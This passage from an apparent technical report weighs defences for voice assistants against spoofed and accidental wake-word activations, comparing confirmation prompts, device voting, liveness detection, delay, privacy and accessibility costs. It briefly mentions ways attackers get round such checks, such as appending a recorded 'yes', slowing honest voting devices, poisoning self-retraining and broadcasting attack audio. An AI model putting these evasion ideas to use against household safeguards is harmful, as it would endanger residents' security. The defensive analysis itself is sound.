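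The assistant could ask for confirmation instead of refusing. The owner would then answer 219 extra questions a year, which would take 18 minutes at five seconds each. But an attacker can add a "yes" to the recording after a suitable pause. A tap on the owner's phone is a stronger confirmation because it doesn't rely on sound. The assistant could also ask the person to repeat a random number, which a recording made in advance wouldn't contain.

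Another option is to run the check only before commands that could cause serious harm, such as unlocking a door. The table is based on the assumption that the owner gives one such command a day.

| Response to an alarm | Genuine requests affected in a year | Stops recording after an accidental activation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every suspicious wake-up | 219 | Yes, if the check runs before the upload |
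| Ask after every suspicious wake-up | 219 | No, the assistant has to listen for the answer |
| Refuse only suspicious risky commands | 11 | No |
| Ask only about suspicious risky commands | 11 | No |

Checking only risky commands cuts refusals by 95%. It also lets the check use a whole sentence instead of a single word. This is probably the best choice against attacks, but it doesn't protect privacy, because the assistant has already woken and sent the sound to the cloud. A household that cares about both could use a lenient check to cancel activations obviously caused by the television, and a strict one only for door lock commands.

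Asking after every suspicious wake-up also interrupts people watching television. If the television wakes the assistant 1.6 times a day and the check catches 95% of those cases, the assistant will ask about three times every two days whether anyone spoke to it.

### Delay and computing load

The checks also make people wait. Ahmed and colleagues measured the delay of an EKOS vote with ten keyword models spread over five computers and phones. Over 100 requests, the vote took 0.32 seconds on average, with a median of 0.21 seconds and a range of 0.20 to 1.53 seconds.

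Half of the requests therefore took almost exactly the minimum time, and the other half took about 0.43 seconds on average. Someone with 20 wake-ups a day would experience a delay like the longest one about once every five days. The keyword models take only 1 to 10 milliseconds on a phone, so most of the delay comes from elsewhere, presumably the network and the software that collects the votes.

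The main assistant waits for the slowest device, so adding a phone lengthens the delay only if that phone is slower than the rest. An assistant could avoid the worst delays by setting a deadline and counting only the votes that arrive in time. An attacker might then try to slow the honest devices down, so the designer would also need a rule for missing votes.

Ahmed and colleagues write that the delay doesn't degrade the user's experience, because Amazon's cloud verification and the coordination among nearby Echos take about as long. They didn't test this with users. If the vote has to finish before the upload begins, its delay adds to the cloud's. But the assistant can store what the owner says during the vote. With a command like "Alexa, turn on the kitchen light", the vote would usually finish before the owner stops speaking. People who wait for the device to light up before they continue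 would notice the delay more.

The other defences have different costs, and their measured times are not directly comparable.

| Defence | Measured processing time | Test hardware | What the household needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EKOS vote | 0.21 s at the median | Five networked devices | An app on other devices |
| ArrayID | 0.12 to 0.38 s | Desktop computer | A ring of microphones and a training session |
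| SpotOn | 0.80 s for each second of sound | Raspberry Pi 4 | A processor of similar speed |
| MetaGuardian | None | Resin cover | A cover over every microphone |

Developers can reduce the computing load by shrinking the model. Jabbeen and colleagues began with a 28 MB transformer that took 584 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi. They removed parts that did nearly the same work as others, deleted weak connections and stored the remaining values with less precision. The smaller model took up 3.3 MB and needed 115 milliseconds, but it resisted attacks less well than the original. They left energy use and heat on watch-sized devices to future work.

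Doing more of the work in advance can also reduce the delay for users. SpotOn's alternative is to train a separate model for each device on shuffled features. This adds almost no delay at home, but training one model took 26 minutes, which the researchers consider reasonable for each device. Training models for a million devices would take about 433,000 hours of computing, or one year's work for 50 machines. A manufacturer would also have to store and update a million different models.

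Owners must spend time giving ArrayID samples of their speech. Meng and colleagues obtained 99.14% accuracy when each user supplied an average of 51 commands, which takes about two and a half minutes. With 263 commands, or 13 minutes of speech, accuracy rose to 99.84%, eliminating about four fifths of the errors. The longer session also needs a quiet room with nobody else talking, which may be hard to arrange in a family home.

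Meng and colleagues suggest that the assistant could replace most of that session by learning from the commands it hears in ordinary use, but they warn that an attacker could feed misleading examples to a system that retrains itself. Some retraining may be necessary anyway. They tested whether accuracy lasted over time with only one participant over two days. It stayed above 98%, but they concede that a person's mood or manner of speaking could change the result.

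### More devices that listen

Votes among devices reveal little beyond when someone might have addressed the assistant. But voting adds a privacy risk because the EKOS app reads each device's microphone in the background. An attacker who took over the app on one device could record the room.

If each device had a 1% chance of such a takeover in a year, independent of the others, a household with five devices would have a 4.9% chance of at least one. The 1% is only an illustration, and many of these devices already run software that can use the microphone. But a phone, unlike a kitchen speaker, also goes to bedrooms, offices and doctors' surgeries. An app that stopped listening whenever the phone left the home network would avoid much of this exposure.

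Even between votes, the phones have to keep the microphone on and store recent sound, and Ahmed and colleagues didn't report how this affects the battery. Running all the models in the assistant itself would avoid both problems, but it would lose the benefit of having devices in different positions.

Other proposals use cameras instead of extra microphones. Ahmed and colleagues cite one system that reads lip movements and another that wakes the assistant when a person looks towards it and speaks at a suitable volume. They object that both put an always-on camera in the home. Their own design is less intrusive, but the household must still accept more sensing in return for fewer mistaken recordings. That may be worthwhile for someone who worries mainly about the manufacturer's servers, but it might not be for someone who worries about malware on a teenager's laptop.

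### People the checks refuse

Some people who can't speak use a speech-generating device, which turns typed or selected words into synthetic speech and plays it through a loudspeaker. A perfect liveness detector would refuse them every time. In the example of 20 wake-ups a day, that is 7,300 refusals a year. A test like ArrayID's would count every refusal as a success, because it classifies all loudspeaker audio as an attack.

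Without a liveness detector, an Echo seems to accept synthetic voices readily. A synthetic voice spoke every genuine "Alexa" in the offline test of five Echos, and the Echo nearest the loudspeaker detected 68 of the 69 recordings the researchers had kept. Ahmed and colleagues suggest adding liveness detection to EKOS, which would block such voices.

An exemption for the user's synthetic voice would be easy to abuse, because many people may use the same stock voice and an attacker could produce "Alexa, open the door" with the same software. A safer solution is to pair the speech-generating device with the assistant over the home network. The device can then send the command with proof of where it came from, and the assistant doesn't have to check the sound. A wake button would be simpler but would exclude users who can't reach or press it. If the only alternative is to turn off the detector,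 the people who rely most on voice control for doors and lights lose its protection.

Filters and votes don't, in principle, exclude synthetic voices, because they check which word a sound contains, whatever produced it. A designer could therefore use filters and votes to protect the wake word on every wake-up, and require a paired device or a phone confirmation for risky commands.

Distance already causes many refusals before a designer adds any check. In the offline Echo test, the device 0.7 m from the loudspeaker missed one "Alexa" in 69, while the two devices at 3 m missed 18 and nine, so the exact position or background noise mattered too. For someone at a bad spot in the room, a check that refused a further 3% would hardly be noticeable. But a check's error rate can rise along with the keyword spotter's, as ArrayID's did with louder noise, so someone the spotter often misses may also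 be refused more often by the check.

The direction a person faced made a smaller difference to ArrayID. It refused no commands from people facing the microphones, 0.43% from those facing away, 0.59% from those turned left and 1.08% from those turned right. Someone who talks to the assistant while facing the stove would therefore be refused somewhat more often than someone who turns to face it.

Sliced models and liveness detectors could both make more errors on children's voices. A man's voice at 120 Hz has six harmonics below 750 Hz, the top of EKOS's lowest band. A child's voice at 300 Hz has only two, so a model that relies on that band has less to recognise. A detector that treats weak bass as the sign of a small loudspeaker might also mistake the child for one. These predictions come from the physics of the voice, and an experiment with children could prove them wrong.

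The main results for EKOS, ArrayID and SpotOn don't separate children from adults or one accent from another. The closest evidence is that ArrayID is less accurate for people missing from its training data, which shows how much an unfamiliar voice can matter but not which voices the system handles worst.

Under the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 750 utterances from each of two groups to distinguish a 3% false-rejection rate in one from a 6% rate in the other. The utterances would have to come from many different speakers, because hundreds of recordings of one child are weak evidence about other children.

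People with unfamiliar accents may also have more accidental activations. In the television tests, *Narcos* woke the smart speakers most often relative to its amount of dialogue, and its triggers were mostly Spanish or poorly pronounced English. Dubois and colleagues infer that people who don't speak English clearly may be more likely to wake a device by accident. They tested actors in television series, so this remains a hypothesis about real households. If it is right, lowering the threshold to help these people would also make devices record more of their conversations by mistake.

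### What manufacturers offer

Manufacturers have mostly adopted measures that improve convenience or privacy. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Google added a setting that lets owners choose how readily a speaker responds to its wake word. The setting offers little security, because an attacker's sound will still activate the speaker if it scores well above the detection threshold.

Nearby Echos also coordinate so that only one answers, a feature Amazon called Echo Spatial Perception. It is a convenience rather than a safeguard, because it only chooses among devices that have already woken.

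Choosing a different wake word can reduce accidental activations without adding delay or hardware. In the television tests, Echo Dots set to "Alexa" woke by mistake less often than those set to "Echo". Changing the word protects privacy more than security, because an attacker who learns the household's choice can target that word.

Other measures limit the harm after a mistake. Amazon and Google let users see their recordings, which can help an owner discover an attack after it has happened. Alexa's history labels activations that the cloud rejected as audio "not intended for Alexa". In 2020, Apple's HomePod and the Harman Kardon speaker didn't offer such a list. The existing lists were nearly complete, with only four activations missing that Dubois and colleagues had caught on camera, although network traffic suggested that the speakers had sent audio in three of those cases.

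After public criticism, Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook stopped enrolling users by default in programmes in which people transcribed their recordings. Apple also announced that Siri would process speech on the user's device. Both steps reduce the number of strangers who might hear an accidental recording, but neither prevents an attacker's command from waking the assistant.

Some scenes that had woken the Echo Dots in the television tests in November 2019 rarely did so in February 2020. This change was much less visible in the other brands. Dubois and colleagues suggest that Amazon might be building profiles of the voices or content the devices pick up, but they couldn't confirm this from outside the company. If they are right, the owner gets fewer mistaken recordings, but the system stores more information about the household.

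Voice matching, which compares a speaker with registered users, can be a convenience, as when an assistant uses it to choose whose calendar to read, or a security measure, as when an assistant refuses purchases from unknown voices. Ahmed and colleagues recommend combining such a restriction with EKOS. Like any speaker verification, voice matching is vulnerable to recordings and cloned voices. It would also reject a registered user whose voice is hoarse from a cold, so a household would need another way to confirm a purchase.

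Suppressing wake words in broadcasts can be a convenience or a security measure, depending on how it is done. A manufacturer that knows about an advertisement in advance can give its devices a fingerprint of the sound so that they ignore it. This prevents annoying activations but doesn't protect against a recording the manufacturer has never heard. A server that detected the same sound waking devices in thousands of homes at once could also block unknown broadcasts, including malicious ones. It would have to receive sound from some homes before it could detect the pattern, and it would miss an attack song that people stream at different times.
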